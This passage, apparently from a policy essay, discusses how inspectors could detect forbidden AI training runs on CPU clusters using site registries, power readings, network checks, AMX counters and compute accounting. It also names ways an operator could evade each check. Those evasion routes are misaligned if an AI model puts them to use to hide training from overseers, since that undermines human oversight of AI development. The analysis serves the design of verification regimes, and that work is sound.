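The site registry is the most reliable of these controls, but it would record the cluster as one of many large data centres, and someone would still have to work out what the site was for.

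Power readings might distinguish a cluster used for training from a commercial cloud region. A training run keeps every server busy day and night for weeks, whereas the load in a commercial cloud rises and falls with its customers' working day. The readings would not distinguish the cluster from a research centre, where queued jobs also keep the machine full. Scher and Thiergart are sceptical of outside measurements in any case. A government could disguise a training run by slowing it down by, say, 20%.

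The network is harder to disguise from an inspector inside the building, because training on CPUs needs much faster links between servers than most cloud work does. Finding links like LineShine's across 15,000 servers would give the inspector good reason to ask what they were for. A weather service or physics laboratory could have a legitimate use for them, since its simulations also need fast networks.

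An inspector can learn more from heavy use of the matrix circuits on a CPU than on an accelerator. Almost any serious work on an accelerator involves matrix arithmetic, so heavy use of those circuits proves little. Most ordinary software and most scientific simulations hardly use a CPU's matrix engine. Intel's chips have a counter that records how long their matrix engine, AMX, is busy, and a reading that stayed high on thousands of servers at once would be strong evidence of AI work. It wouldn't show whether the owner was training a model or running one, and a developer could avoid it by using only the vector units, though the work would run much more slowly. The owner also controls the software that reads the counter. Inspectors would have to install their own software or have the CPU sign the reading, and no CPU maker offers signed readings as a standard service.

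Scher and Thiergart describe a more thorough method called compute accounting. The operator records all the work its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator passes if the hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. If the limit were 10^24 operations, a tenth of what the 31,000 Xeons can do in 90 days, the operator would have to account for more than nine-tenths of their time. A research centre might manage this, because it usually knows which project ran each job. A cloud company with thousands of customers could show who rented each server, but not what each customer ran on it, especially if they used confidential computing.

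Inspectors could enforce limits on the network without seeing anyone's data. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing accelerators into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and links to the outside that are too slow for training. Inspectors could check the cables and switches, then watch them with cameras. The accelerators could still answer users' text requests, which require little data transfer. But many CPU servers fetch files from storage elsewhere in the building, so the same limit would slow a lot of ordinary cloud work.

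A cloud company that trained a model on its own CPUs would be the hardest case to detect. It would already have the building, the electricity supply and thousands of customers, and its servers would have arrived over several years in routine orders. Its power bill and purchase records would therefore give inspectors no particular reason to visit. They could look for an unusually fast network or high matrix-engine readings only once they were inside the building.
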